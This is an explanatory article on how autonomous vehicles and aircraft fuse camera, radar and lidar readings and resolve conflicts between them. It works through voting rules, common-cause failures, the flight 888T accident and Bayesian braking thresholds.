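# Sensor conflict and sensor attacks in autonomous vehicles and other autonomous systems

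## How sensors are combined and what counts as a conflict

Autonomous vehicles, ships and aircraft work out where they are and what surrounds them from several kinds of sensor at once: cameras, radar, lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses), satellite positioning and inertial sensors. Engineers call each kind a modality. Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings or of the vehicle's position. No single sensor works in all weather and at every distance, so a vehicle with several can rely on one where another works poorly. But the readings sometimes contradict each other, and a vehicle at speed has to act before anyone can find out which is wrong.

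A sensor conflict is a set of readings that cannot all be true of the same scene, given each sensor's normal error. For example, if a lidar and a radar are each normally accurate to about 0.3 m, readings of 80.0 m and 80.4 m for the distance to a parked van are consistent, but readings of 80.0 m and 95 m conflict (the numbers are illustrative). The system responds to a conflict according to its arbitration rule, which engineers may have written by hand or a neural network may have learned from examples. An attacker can cause or hide a conflict by spoofing a sensor, which means feeding it a false signal that it cannot distinguish from a real one.

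### A car with 80 metres to decide

For example, a car might be driving along a motorway at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) when its radar reports a stationary object in the lane 80 m ahead, while its camera shows open road. If the car takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², it travels 13.9 m before braking starts and another v²/2a = 64.3 m while braking, so it needs about 78 m to stop.

That leaves a margin of less than 2 m, which the car covers in about 0.07 s. A camera that takes 30 images a second delivers one more image in that time, perhaps two. If the object is real and the car waits for better evidence, it hits the object at about 12 km/h after a delay of a tenth of a second, or at 43 km/h after half a second.

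A car can fail to report an object that is there (a miss) or report a phantom object, one that is not there (a false alarm). Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, written at the chip maker Intel, treats misses as the main danger, since a false alarm only makes the ride uncomfortable as long as the drivers behind keep a safe distance. But Weast concedes that human drivers often follow too closely. When they do, braking hard for a phantom object on a motorway can also injure people.

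### What each sensor measures

A camera records light from a scene. It can measure an object's direction to within a fraction of a degree and tell a red traffic light from a green one. It does not measure distance, which software has to infer from the size of objects, the point where they meet the road, or a second camera. Darkness, glare, rain and dirt on the lens degrade the image.

Lidar and radar measure distance by sending out energy and timing the echo. The distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. For an object 80 m away, t is about 530 billionths of a second, and a timing error of one billionth of a second changes the measured distance by 15 cm. Lidar sends infrared pulses in many directions and produces a cloud of points that shows the shapes of objects, day or night. Fog and heavy rain scatter the pulses. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis,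 says it redesigned its latest lidar to reduce problems from road spray and from distortion around highly reflective signs.

Automotive radar sends a radio signal of steadily changing frequency and compares the echo with the signal it is sending when the echo arrives. The difference in frequency gives the distance, and the shift that motion adds to the echo (the Doppler effect) gives the speed towards or away from the car. Radio waves pass through fog and rain. But radar measures angle only coarsely, and many automotive sets do not measure height, so a steel plate on the road, a sign gantry above it and a stopped lorry can all produce similar returns. The Doppler reading does not separate them either, because all three approach the car at the car's own speed. This is one reason a radar return from a stationary object is, on its own, weak evidence of an obstacle.

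Inertial sensors track position when satellite signals are lost, and satellite fixes correct the drift that inertial sensors accumulate. A satellite receiver needs signals from at least four satellites because it has to solve for three coordinates and its own clock error. Tall buildings and foliage can block those signals. An inertial unit needs no outside signal. Its gyroscopes and accelerometers measure rotation and acceleration, from which software computes orientation, then speed, then position. Measurement errors accumulate in this calculation, so that, for example, a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² would grow into a position error of 18 m within a minute.

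Of the three outward-looking sensors, Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, rate camera and lidar as poor in fog and only radar as high. Fog can therefore produce a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several sensors fail together. Calculations that assume sensors fail independently underestimate the risk of such failures. Weast puts the chance that a human driver causes an injury accident in an hour of driving at 2 × 10⁻⁵. Two independent sensing systems, each no better than that, would fail together with a probability of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If, for illustration, 1% of each system's failures came from a shared cause, the joint probability would be about 2 × 10⁻⁷, five hundred times higher. Weast proposes putting cameras in one system and radar with lidar in the other, but fog degrades part of each.

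### Raw data, features or finished detections

A designer can combine the sensors at three places in the processing chain. Wei and colleagues describe them with three functions. An encoder E turns data into features, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its answer. A decoder H turns features into a result, such as a list of objects. A fusion step G merges whatever it receives. With raw data D₁ to Dₙ from n sensors and a final output Z, the designs differ in where G stands:

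- Early fusion: Z = H(E(G(D₁, …, Dₙ)))
- Feature-level fusion: Z = H(G(E(D₁), …, E(Dₙ)))
- Late fusion: Z = G(H(E(D₁)), …, H(E(Dₙ)))

Early fusion might give each lidar point the colour of the camera pixel it falls on. This discards no data but requires precise alignment. In their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn that a milliradian (0.06°) of yaw, or rotation left or right, can become a metre of error at long range. Yaw alone causes that much error at a kilometre, but only 8 cm at 80 m. Pitch, or tilt up or down, causes much larger errors when distance is estimated from the point where an object touches the ground in a camera image. In an illustrative case with a camera 1.5 m above the road, the line of sight to that point at 80 m slopes down by only 19 milliradians, so a single milliradian of pitch error changes the estimated distance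 by more than 4 m.

Feature-level fusion usually works on a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the ground around the vehicle into which each sensor's network writes its features. Wei and colleagues call it the most widely used approach, and *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds the same preference among recent camera-radar models. The labels are not always consistent, so where a system combines its data is a better basis for judging it than what the design is called. For example, the camera-radar study classifies a design that joins features after separate encoders as late fusion, but by the formulas above it is feature-level fusion.

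In late fusion, each sensor's detector produces its own list of objects, and software merges the lists. This is modular and needs little bandwidth, but the software cannot recover evidence that a detector has discarded. Suppose the camera's detector gives the object at 80 m a confidence of 0.3 and discards everything under 0.5. The fusion step then receives an empty list from the camera, just as it would if the road were empty. *CLOCs* (2020), a method for fusing camera and lidar detections, avoids this by keeping low-scoring candidates and applying the cut-off only to the fused score.

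The choice of fusion level also affects whether engineers can see a conflict. In late fusion, they can see when an entry in one sensor's list is missing from another's. A feature-level network combines the conflicting data in its intermediate values and outputs a single score, so engineers have to build something extra to detect the disagreement. Gammelli and colleagues recommend feature-level fusion within a vehicle for its accuracy, with an additional path close to the raw data where the safety case requires one, such as an emergency brake that reads the radar directly.

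### Matching a camera box to a lidar box

Late fusion needs a test for whether two detectors have found the same object. The camera detector outputs a rectangle in the image, and the lidar detector outputs a box in space with a position, three dimensions and a heading. Software projects the corners of the lidar box into the image, draws a rectangle around them, and computes the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two rectangles share divided by the total area they cover. Under the late-fusion rule in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on the perception of autonomous cars (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), the boxes belong to one object if the IoU exceeds a threshold. The reasoning, according to *CLOCs*, is that correct detections of the same object produce the same rectangle, while false detections seldom coincide.

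The IoU test tolerates less position error for narrow objects, including pedestrians, whom the car most needs to detect. For two equal rectangles of width w, with one shifted sideways by s, the IoU is (w − s)/(w + s), which falls to one half when the shift reaches a third of the width. With an illustrative threshold of 0.5, a car 1.8 m wide loses its match at an offset of 0.6 m, and a pedestrian 0.5 m wide loses it at 17 cm. A pedestrian crossing the road at 1.5 m/s covers 17 cm in 0.11 s, so a difference of 0.1 s between the camera's and lidar's clocks is almost enough to break the match.

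The overlap between a camera rectangle and a projected lidar box can be misleading even when the sensors' clocks are synchronized. *BiTrack* (2024), a camera-lidar tracking method, describes how the camera's rectangle covers only the visible part of a partly hidden object, while the projected lidar box covers the whole object. Projected boxes of neighbouring objects also overlap each other, and rectangles include empty space at their corners. *BiTrack* therefore counts how many lidar points fall inside the object's outline in the image, though points from several objects can still fall inside one outline if the sensors are badly calibrated.

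After a failed match, a system may keep or discard the unmatched detections, depending on its design. *DeepFusionMOT* (2022), which tracks objects from frame to frame, keeps both, one as a camera-only object and one as a lidar-only object. If both detections came from the same van, the car tracks it as two objects. *EagerMOT* (2021) also keeps unmatched detections, as partial observations, and then tries to match the camera-only ones to objects it is already tracking. *VaLID* (2024) uses the camera to verify lidar detections and discards those it can't confirm. This cut false alarms by an average of 73.6% for one lidar detector and 54.2% for another, but it also discarded a few detections of real objects.

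The radar return at 80 m has no match in the camera image. The first policy keeps the object on the list, and the second drops it. Either way, the matching code resolves the conflict before any explicit arbitration rule runs.

### Four causes that look alike

Ordinary noise is always present. Designers usually model it as a symmetric spread around the true value, although Gammelli and colleagues point out that some surfaces make a sonar overestimate distance, which skews its errors to one side. In a list of detections, noise appears as flicker, as when a detector finds an object in 59 images and misses it in the sixtieth. The camera may have missed the object this time, or the radar may have picked up a stray echo.

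A sensor can also be in conditions it can't work in, such as when mud covers the lens or the sun is low over the road. It then makes the same kind of error repeatedly for as long as the condition lasts. For example, a camera facing the sun can miss the same stopped van in image after image.

When sensors are misaligned, the combined result is wrong even though each sensor works properly. Temperature, wear and firmware updates all shift a calibration that was correct when the vehicle left the workshop. If a radar twists by 2° on its bracket, an object 80 m away appears 2.8 m to the side of its true position, which can make a van on the hard shoulder appear to be in the lane. Timing errors have a similar effect. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a radar reading that reaches the computer 30 ms after the measurement. At 100 km/h the car has moved 0.8 m by then, nearly half of its margin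 in the running example.

The remaining cause is deliberate manipulation, such as sending the radar a false echo or hiding a real object from the camera. Khan and colleagues add that an attacker can target the logic that reconciles conflicting readings, which makes the redundancy itself the weak point.

All four reach the software in the same form, as a reading that differs from what the system predicted. Gammelli and colleagues recommend monitoring one number per sensor, the squared difference between measurement and prediction, scaled by the difference that normal errors would produce. In their examples, this number rises when heat shifts a camera's alignment or rain spoils its images, and it becomes more spread out when satellite fixes arrive late. A clumsy spoofing attack would raise it too. The number can reveal a problem but doesn't identify the cause, and the remedy depends on the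 cause. An engineer can average out noise and correct for a twisted bracket. If mud covers a sensor, the car should rely more on its other sensors, but that same response helps an attacker who has blinded one sensor so that the car will trust false data from another.

Given enough time, a system can tell some of the causes apart. Noise changes from image to image, a twisted bracket shifts every object in proportion to its distance, and fog affects a sensor's whole view, though a patient attacker can imitate any of these. The car in the example has less than a tenth of a second, so it has to rely on its prior, which is what the system assumes before it takes the current readings into account. The prior includes how often a stopped object stands in a motorway lane, how often this radar reports one that is not there, and how often this camera misses one that is. A map can also serve as a prior.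 Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* uses the word for the company's detailed road maps, which Waymo treats as one more input, a kind of memory alongside the sensors. If the map shows a sign gantry 80 m ahead, the radar return has a harmless explanation. If it shows nothing there, the car has one reading for braking and one against.

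## Choosing a voting rule

In the motorway example, the radar reports an object 80 m ahead and the camera shows open road. A third sensor can break the tie. Suppose the car also has a lidar, and each sensor reports whether there is an obstacle in the lane. The simplest arbitration rules count these reports. The car can brake if any sensor reports an obstacle, if at least two do, or only if all three do. Here, the car brakes under the "any" rule and drives on under the "all" rule. Under the "two out of three" rule, it brakes only if the lidar also reports an obstacle.

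### Any, all, or two out of three

Let p be the probability that a sensor misses an obstacle, and q the probability that it reports one on an empty road. Assume for now that the sensors fail independently.

Under "any", the car misses an obstacle only if all three sensors miss it, which has probability p³. But it brakes unnecessarily if even one sensor gives a false alarm, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)³, or roughly 3q. Under "all", the probability of a miss is 1 − (1 − p)³, or roughly 3p, and the probability of unnecessary braking is q³. Under "two out of three", the car misses the obstacle if exactly two sensors miss it, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do. The probability is 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³, and the same formula with q in place of p gives the probability of unnecessary braking.

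With illustrative values of 1% for both p and q, the rules compare as follows.

| Brake if an obstacle is reported by | Misses | at p = 1% | False alarms | at q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any sensor | p³ | 0.0001% | 1 − (1 − q)³ | 2.97% |
| all three sensors | 1 − (1 − p)³ | 2.97% | q³ | 0.0001% |
| at least two of three | 3p² − 2p³ | 0.03% | 3q² − 2q³ | 0.03% |

Equal rates of false alarms and misses produce many more false alarms than misses, because empty road is much more common than obstacles. If one stretch of road in a thousand contains an obstacle (again illustrative), a car that brakes on any sensor's report brakes for about 30 phantom objects for every real one. A car that requires two of three sensors to agree brakes for one phantom for every three or four real obstacles. Thirty false hard stops per real obstacle would be difficult to defend on a motorway, even for someone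 who, like Weast, worries mainly about misses.

Adding a fourth sensor improves the trade-off between misses and false alarms. If the car brakes when two out of four sensors report an obstacle, it misses an obstacle only when at least three sensors miss it, which has probability 4p³ − 3p⁴, or 0.0004%. False alarms double to about 0.06%. Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer (2022), in *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems*, studied permanent breakdowns of sensors and processors instead, and also found two out of four considerably more reliable than two out of three. They note that nuclear power plants and spacecraft use two out of four, while the car industry mostly discusses smaller systems.

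In their calculation, the "any" arrangement lasts longest, since it works until the last component breaks. They reject it because it has no majority against which to check a component's output, so a faulty component can go on supplying bad data. They prefer majority systems, but without repair these eventually become less reliable than a single component. If each component still works with probability R, a two-out-of-three system works with probability 3R² − 2R³, which exceeds R only while R is above one half. At the processor failure rate they assume, one per 10,000 hours, R falls to one half after about 6,900 hours. A private car driven 300 hours a year takes 23 years to reach that point, but a taxi in constant use takes less than ten months.

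### Misses with a shared cause

The figure of 0.03% depends on independence. Suppose that a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a cause that blinds all three at once. This shared cause strikes with probability 0.1%, and each sensor has another 0.9% of misses of its own. The car now misses the obstacle with probability

0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³) ≈ 0.00124,

or about 0.12%, four times as much as before. The "any" rule suffers far more. Its misses rise from 0.0001% to 0.1%, a thousandfold increase, because the shared cause defeats the rule however many sensors the designer adds. Only "all" does slightly better than before (2.8% instead of 3%), since misses that coincide spoil fewer separate occasions.

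If each sensor misses a fraction p of obstacles, and a share β of those misses has a common cause, a two-out-of-three vote misses roughly βp + 3p² of obstacles. The two terms are equal when β = 3p, so with sensors that miss 1% of obstacles, shared misses cause as many failures as independent ones when β is just 3%. Halving p cuts the independent term to a quarter but the shared term only to a half, so shared misses make up a larger part of the total as sensors improve, and nearly all of it in a good system. At that point, removing a common cause, for example by giving each sensor its own power supply, helps more than improving any single sensor.

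### How many sensors it takes to outvote a fault

Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault, but not which sensor is wrong. If the radar reports an object at 80 m and the camera reports none, either the camera has missed an object or the radar has produced a false alarm. The readings are the same in both cases, so any fixed rule based only on these readings is wrong in one of them. To do better, the software needs more information, such as a prior, a sensor's report on its own condition, or a third reading.

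The same reasoning applies to larger numbers. Suppose up to f sensors may fail arbitrarily, meaning they can report anything, including the same false value. With 2f sensors, f might report an obstacle while the other f report open road. Either half could be faulty, so the readings again fit two opposite situations. With 2f + 1 sensors, at least f + 1 report correctly, so the faulty ones are always in the minority. Outvoting one arbitrary fault therefore takes three sensors, and outvoting two takes five. A car with one camera, one radar and one lidar can tolerate a single fault, but an attacker who controls two of them can decide the result of the vote.

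This limit assumes that one voter sees every reading. If several computers vote separately and a faulty component can send each of them a different value, keeping them in agreement takes 3f + 1 components. The exception is when messages carry signatures that a faulty component cannot forge.

Tolerating faults takes far fewer sensors when the faults are easy to detect. If a broken sensor always stops reporting or flags its own failure, f + 1 sensors are enough to tolerate f faults, because the system can rely on any sensor that is still reporting. Software should therefore distinguish between "no obstacle detected" and "sensor blind". Suppose mud covers the camera in the earlier example with illustrative 1% sensors. If the software counts the blind camera as a vote for open road, the car brakes only when the radar and the lidar both report the obstacle, and the miss rate rises from 0.03% to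 about 2%. If the software detects that the camera is blind, it can exclude the camera from the vote and brake when either remaining sensor reports an obstacle. The miss rate then falls to 0.01%, but the false-alarm rate is about 2%.

### Voting on a distance

Distance sensors almost never return exactly the same number, so counting identical readings does not work. Keith Marzullo proposed a rule that treats each reading as an interval. A reading of 80 m from a sensor accurate to within 2 m becomes [78, 82], and a sensor counts as correct if its interval contains the true value. If at most f of n sensors are faulty, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the intervals. The rule finds every point that lies in at least that many intervals and returns the shortest interval that covers all those points.

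Suppose three sensors return [78, 82], [79, 83] and [95, 99] m, and one may be faulty. The result has to cover every point that lies in at least two intervals. Moving outwards from the car, the software counts how many intervals it is inside:

- from 78 to 79 m: one
- from 79 to 82 m: two
- from 82 to 83 m: one
- from 95 to 99 m: one

Only the stretch from 79 to 82 m lies within at least two of the intervals, so the result is [79, 82]. This is narrower than any of the original intervals, and the reading around 97 m does not affect it.

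A more careful attacker could place the false interval close to the true ones, but would gain little. Both correct intervals contain the stretch from 79 to 82 m, so the result always includes it, whatever the third sensor returns. Every point in the result lies in at least two intervals, and at least one of those is correct, so the result never extends beyond [78, 83]. If the car plans its braking by the near end of the result, the manipulated sensor can shift that end only between 78 and 79 m, so it cannot make the obstacle seem farther away than 79 m.

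These guarantees require that at most one sensor is faulty and that every working sensor's interval contains the true value. The second condition is hard to meet. If a sensor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 m, an interval of ±2 m misses the true distance about one time in twenty, and the rule then treats a healthy sensor as faulty. Wider intervals make this less likely but also make the fused distance less precise. If no point lies in two intervals, the single-fault assumption is false and the software should stop relying on the fused distance. This check doesn't detect two sensors with the same error. If two intervals overlap around 97 m and the third, [78, 82], is the only correct one, the rule returns a distance near 97 m and discards the correct reading.

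### The bound for three subsystems

Engineers at Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, proposed voting as a way to prove that a car is safe without an impossible amount of test driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets a target of at most one accident caused by a sensing error in 10⁹ hours. Testing the whole system directly to that standard would take more than 10⁹ hours of recorded driving, equivalent to a year of driving by 3.3 million cars.

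They propose instead to build three subsystems on different technologies and let each decide whether the current situation is dangerous. The majority wins. The proof does not need full independence. It assumes that for any two subsystems the probability of a joint miss is at most c times the product of their separate miss probabilities:

P(both miss) ≤ c · P(first misses) · P(second misses).

With c = 1, two subsystems miss the same danger no more often than independent subsystems would, and with c = 10, they may do so ten times as often. The majority can miss a danger only if at least two of the three subsystems miss it. If each subsystem misses with probability at most p, both subsystems in a given pair miss with probability at most cp². There are three pairs, so the fused system misses with probability at most 3cp². Making the same assumption about false alarms adds at most another 3cp²,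 for a total of at most 6cp².

If p is 10⁻⁵ per hour and c is 1, the total is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. Testing each subsystem to 10⁻⁵ per hour takes on the order of 10⁵ hours instead of 10⁹.

The argument depends on c, which must be below about 1.7 for the bound to stay under 10⁻⁹ at p = 10⁻⁵. When a fraction β of the misses has a shared cause, c is roughly 1 + β/p, so it grows as the subsystems improve. It stays below 1.7 only if fewer than about one miss in 150,000 has a shared cause. If a tenth did, shared causes alone would make subsystems miss together about once in a million hours, a thousand times more often than the target allows. Testing each subsystem on its own cannot show how many misses have a shared cause, since a miss looks the same whether or not the other subsystems missed too.

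Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the sensors fail in different ways. Radar works in bad weather but reacts to irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog and heavy rain affect both camera and lidar, but the researchers expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report phantom ones, and they bound those two errors separately. Lidar could plausibly report phantom objects when nearby droplets scatter its light back, but fog also weakens the echo from a distant car, so lidar can miss the same objects as the camera. The researchers also argue that in thick fog the affected subsystems should report that driving fast is dangerous, so the car slows down and an emergency stop does little harm. This works if the subsystems can detect how much their sensing has degraded.

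BMW used similar arithmetic in developing its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, give a simplified example in which three sensors meet 1,000 pedestrians and miss none, one and two of them. From these counts they estimate miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, so that even the sensor with a perfect record gets a probability above zero. For sensors of unequal quality the two-out-of-three formula becomes

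p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃,

which gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Demonstrating the same figure for the whole system from the outside would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as much data.

The saving again comes from assuming that the sensors miss independently, as Werling and colleagues do in this first analysis. Suppose conditions blind two of the sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000. The true miss rate would then be about ten times the estimate, yet a sample of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of containing no such case.

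### Decisions that are not yes-or-no

Three yes-or-no answers always have a majority, but three systems predicting the path of a lane may not, because each can give a different curve. Averaging the curves can be worse than picking any one of them. If two curves pass a traffic island on the left and one passes it on the right, the average might run into the island.

Mobileye's answer is a rule called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. A primary system predicts where the lane is, and a guardian checks whether that prediction is valid without making one of its own. If the guardian accepts the prediction, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the prediction of a separate fallback system. Mobileye points out that for a yes-or-no decision this is the same as two-out-of-three voting. With the camera as primary, the radar as guardian and the lidar as fallback, the car follows the camera and radar when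 they agree. When they disagree, it follows the lidar, which necessarily agrees with one of them.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, state that if each of the three systems fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combined error is of order ε². The combined system can go wrong in three ways:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it: ε².
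- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too: ε²(1 − ε).
- The primary is right, the guardian rejects it by mistake, and the fallback is wrong: ε²(1 − ε).

These add up to 3ε² − 2ε³, the two-out-of-three formula. If each system fails once in 1,000 hours, an example rate from Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, the combined system fails about three times in a million hours.

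When the primary and the guardian are wrong at the same time, the car follows the wrong lane and never switches to the fallback, even if the fallback is correct. Suppose a road crew has moved a lane and left the old markings visible. A camera-based primary follows the old markings, and a guardian that compares the primary's prediction with last month's map finds a perfect match. If the guardian missed a tenth of the primary's errors in this way (an illustrative figure), the combined system would fail about 100 times in a million hours instead of three.

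The guardian's sensors, maps and training data should therefore overlap as little as possible with the primary's. The rule also fails when the primary and the fallback share an error, because the guardian rejects one wrong lane and the car switches to another. The rejection still provides a warning, though, and a designer could use it by having the guardian also check the fallback's prediction and stopping the car if neither prediction passes. Mobileye's stated rule does not include this step.

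BMW avoids having to choose between three different answers by voting on a yes-or-no question about safety. In the basic design that Werling and colleagues describe, one channel steers the car smoothly in normal traffic. Separate radar, camera and lidar channels each track objects and check whether the car is keeping a safe distance for its speed. If at least two of the three request emergency braking, the car brakes. The production system is similar, but its normal driving channel combines all the sensors and considers safety constraints itself. If the car's state violates two or more constraints, each computed from a single sensor, the system switches to a safe fallback trajectory.

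The channels vote on whether the car is too close to something, so they do not have to agree on exactly where that object is. This avoids the kind of box matching that fails when a pedestrian's position is off by 17 cm. But unrelated errors can add up. If the radar mistakes a sign gantry for an obstacle while the lidar picks up a cloud of spray, the car counts two votes for braking even though the channels have reported different things. BMW's rule allows some needless braking of this kind, which does less harm at traffic-jam speeds than on an open motorway.

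### Two frozen sensors on flight 888T

On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320, crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. The crew was checking the aircraft's systems before the airline returned it to its owner. The French investigation agency BEA reported on the crash in *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010). Albright (2016) reproduces the findings with comments for pilots.

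An A320 has three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight computers have protections that act before that happens. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the sensors. Water got into sensors 1 and 2 and froze when the aircraft reached cruising altitude. Both sensors stuck within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2° and 3.8°, which were normal values for cruise, and the monitoring system gave no warning.

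About 40 minutes later the crew decided to test the low-speed protections. Airbus's manual specifies about 14,000 feet for this test, but they improvised it at about 3,000. They let the speed fall and waited for the protections to activate, which never happened because the two frozen sensors still indicated a harmless angle. The stall warning sounded at 99 knots. By then the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up, and when the captain applied full thrust, the engines pushed the nose up further. The recording ends 62 seconds after the first warning.

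BEA infers that sensor 3 was still working because the stall warning sounded at close to the correct angle. A two-out-of-three comparison would treat two readings within half a degree of each other as a majority and discard the third sensor as soon as its reading moved away from them. That happened on an Airbus A321 near Pamplona in 2014, when sensors 1 and 2 also stuck in flight. According to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, the flight control system had already rejected the air-data unit for sensor 3. This time the protection acted when it should not have, and the pilots had to hold the stick well back just to fly level. They disabled the protection by switching off one of the two air-data units that agreed.

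The vote was only part of what went wrong on flight 888T. The crew would have had far more room to recover if they had done the test at the proper altitude. But the accident shows how badly the independence assumption can fail for three sensors of the same type, mounted on the same fuselage and rinsed by the same workers. Aviation authorities had already dealt with one shared cause of failure on this aircraft type. Bureau Veritas' *Angle of attack sensors simultaneous positioning at high angle* (1991) ordered A320 operators to disconnect two wires so that a built-in test command could not move sensors 2 and 3 to a high angle together and make the aircraft pitch down.

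An aircraft can reasonably use a more sensitive voting rule for alerting its pilots than for moving its control surfaces, because a false warning distracts the crew, whereas a protection that acts on a false reading can push the nose down. The stall warning on flight 888T evidently did not need two sensors to agree, since it sounded while two of the three were stuck near 4°.

Two estimates of the aircraft's weight also provided evidence against the frozen sensors, independently of sensor 3. One computer estimated the weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. The two figures drifted apart once the sensors froze, and a message to check the weight appeared on a cockpit display, but the crew did not notice it.

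## Weighing the sensors by probability

When the radar reports an object at 80 m and the camera shows open road, a vote between the two is tied. A probability calculation can still give an answer because it accounts for how often each sensor is wrong and how rarely anything stands in a motorway lane.

### Multiplying the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an obstacle once a reading has arrived:

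P(obstacle | reading) = P(reading | obstacle) · P(obstacle) / P(reading)

The equation for an empty road has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other removes it:

P(obstacle | reading) / P(empty | reading) = [P(obstacle) / P(empty)] · [P(reading | obstacle) / P(reading | empty)]

The odds of an obstacle after the reading are therefore the odds beforehand times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the reading if an obstacle is present divided by its probability if there is none. A second sensor multiplies the odds by a second ratio, provided the two sensors err independently both when there is an obstacle and when there is none. Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues (2026) use this formula to combine camera and lidar detections in *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection*.

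For the motorway example, take these illustrative figures. One stretch of road in 1,000 contains an obstacle, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. The radar reports 90% of real obstacles and gives a false return on 1% of empty stretches, so its report has a ratio of 90. The camera stays silent on 5% of real obstacles and on 98% of empty stretches, so its silence has a ratio of 0.05/0.98 = 0.051. The result is

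(1/999) × 90 × 0.051 ≈ 0.0046,

or a probability of about 0.46%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of a million stretches, 1,000 contain an obstacle. The radar reports 900 of these, and the camera misses 45 of the 900. On the 999,000 empty stretches, the radar gives 9,990 false returns, and the camera reports nothing in about 9,790 of those cases. The radar alone therefore reports an obstacle about 9,835 times, and the obstacle is real in 45 of those cases.

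The radar's report alone would raise the probability to 8.3%. If the camera reported an obstacle too, its ratio would be 0.95/0.02 = 47.5 and the probability would be 81%.

### When to brake

A probability of 0.46% doesn't settle whether to brake, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. If p is the probability of an obstacle, braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C(false braking), and driving on has an expected cost of p · C(miss). Braking is cheaper when

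p > C(false braking) / (C(false braking) + C(miss)).

If, for illustration, a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold for braking is 1/101, or about 1%. The car's estimate is 0.46%, so it drives on. In the million stretches above, driving on in this conflict would cause 45 misses, which are as bad as 4,500 needless stops, while braking would cause 9,790 needless stops. Braking becomes the better choice only if a miss is more than about 218 times as bad as a needless stop.

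Under this rule, a vehicle should often brake for an obstacle that is probably not there. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) notes that a bank can likewise be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. Here, a hard stop can cause a rear-end collision whether or not the obstacle is real, so that harm should be counted in both cases. Doing so changes the threshold only from 1/101 to 1/100. The threshold changes more if braking comes too late to prevent all the harm from hitting the obstacle. If braking would prevent only half of it, the benefit equals the harm of 50 needless stops instead of 100, and the threshold rises to about 2%.

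Any braking rule implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a needless stop, though engineers may find it uncomfortable to state one. A designer who rejects the "any" vote above because it causes thirty needless stops per real obstacle has judged a miss to be less than thirty times as bad as a needless stop. That puts the threshold for braking above a 3% probability of an obstacle.

### Evidence that a vote leaves out

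Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. The radar's report then adds 4.5, the camera's silence subtracts 3.0, and the car brakes if the total exceeds a limit set by the prior and the costs. A vote is the special case in which every sensor carries the same weight. For the three sensors with 1% error rates in the voting example, the same prior and costs give a two-out-of-three rule, because one report against two silences gives a probability of 0.001%, while two reports against one silence give 9%.

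The weighted sum also handles a blind sensor without a special rule. Once the software detects mud on the camera, it gives the camera's failure to detect anything a ratio of 1, so the probability stays at the radar's 8.3% and the car brakes.

Ratios can also preserve weak evidence. In the earlier example, the camera's detector discarded the object because its confidence was only 0.3. Suppose, for illustration, that scores near 0.3 are twice as common for real obstacles as for empty road. The correct ratio is then 2 instead of 0.051, and the probability of an obstacle is 15%, well above the braking threshold.

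Venkatachalam and colleagues estimated such likelihood ratios from recorded data. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on 4,488 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, and set both to report even very doubtful detections. For each detector, they collected the scores for real objects and the scores for empty parts of the scene, and smoothed each group into a curve. The likelihood ratio for a score is the height of the real-object curve at that score divided by the height of the empty-scene curve.

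Fusing the two detectors this way gave an average precision of 0.59 for pedestrians in clear weather, against 0.45 for lidar alone and 0.43 for the camera alone. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a detector finds more pedestrians with fewer false alarms. The gain is large for a method that leaves both detectors unchanged, but 0.59 is still far below what emergency braking would require.

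### Evidence counted twice

The multiplication treats every factor as new evidence. Suppose the radar's return reaches the fusion software twice, once directly and once in a list of tracked objects that another computer built partly from the same radar. The software multiplies by 90 twice and gets a probability of 29% instead of 0.46%. The car then brakes hard, although the evidence justified driving on. Gammelli and colleagues list this as one way measurement streams become dependent. Streams can also be dependent because they share a map or a prior.

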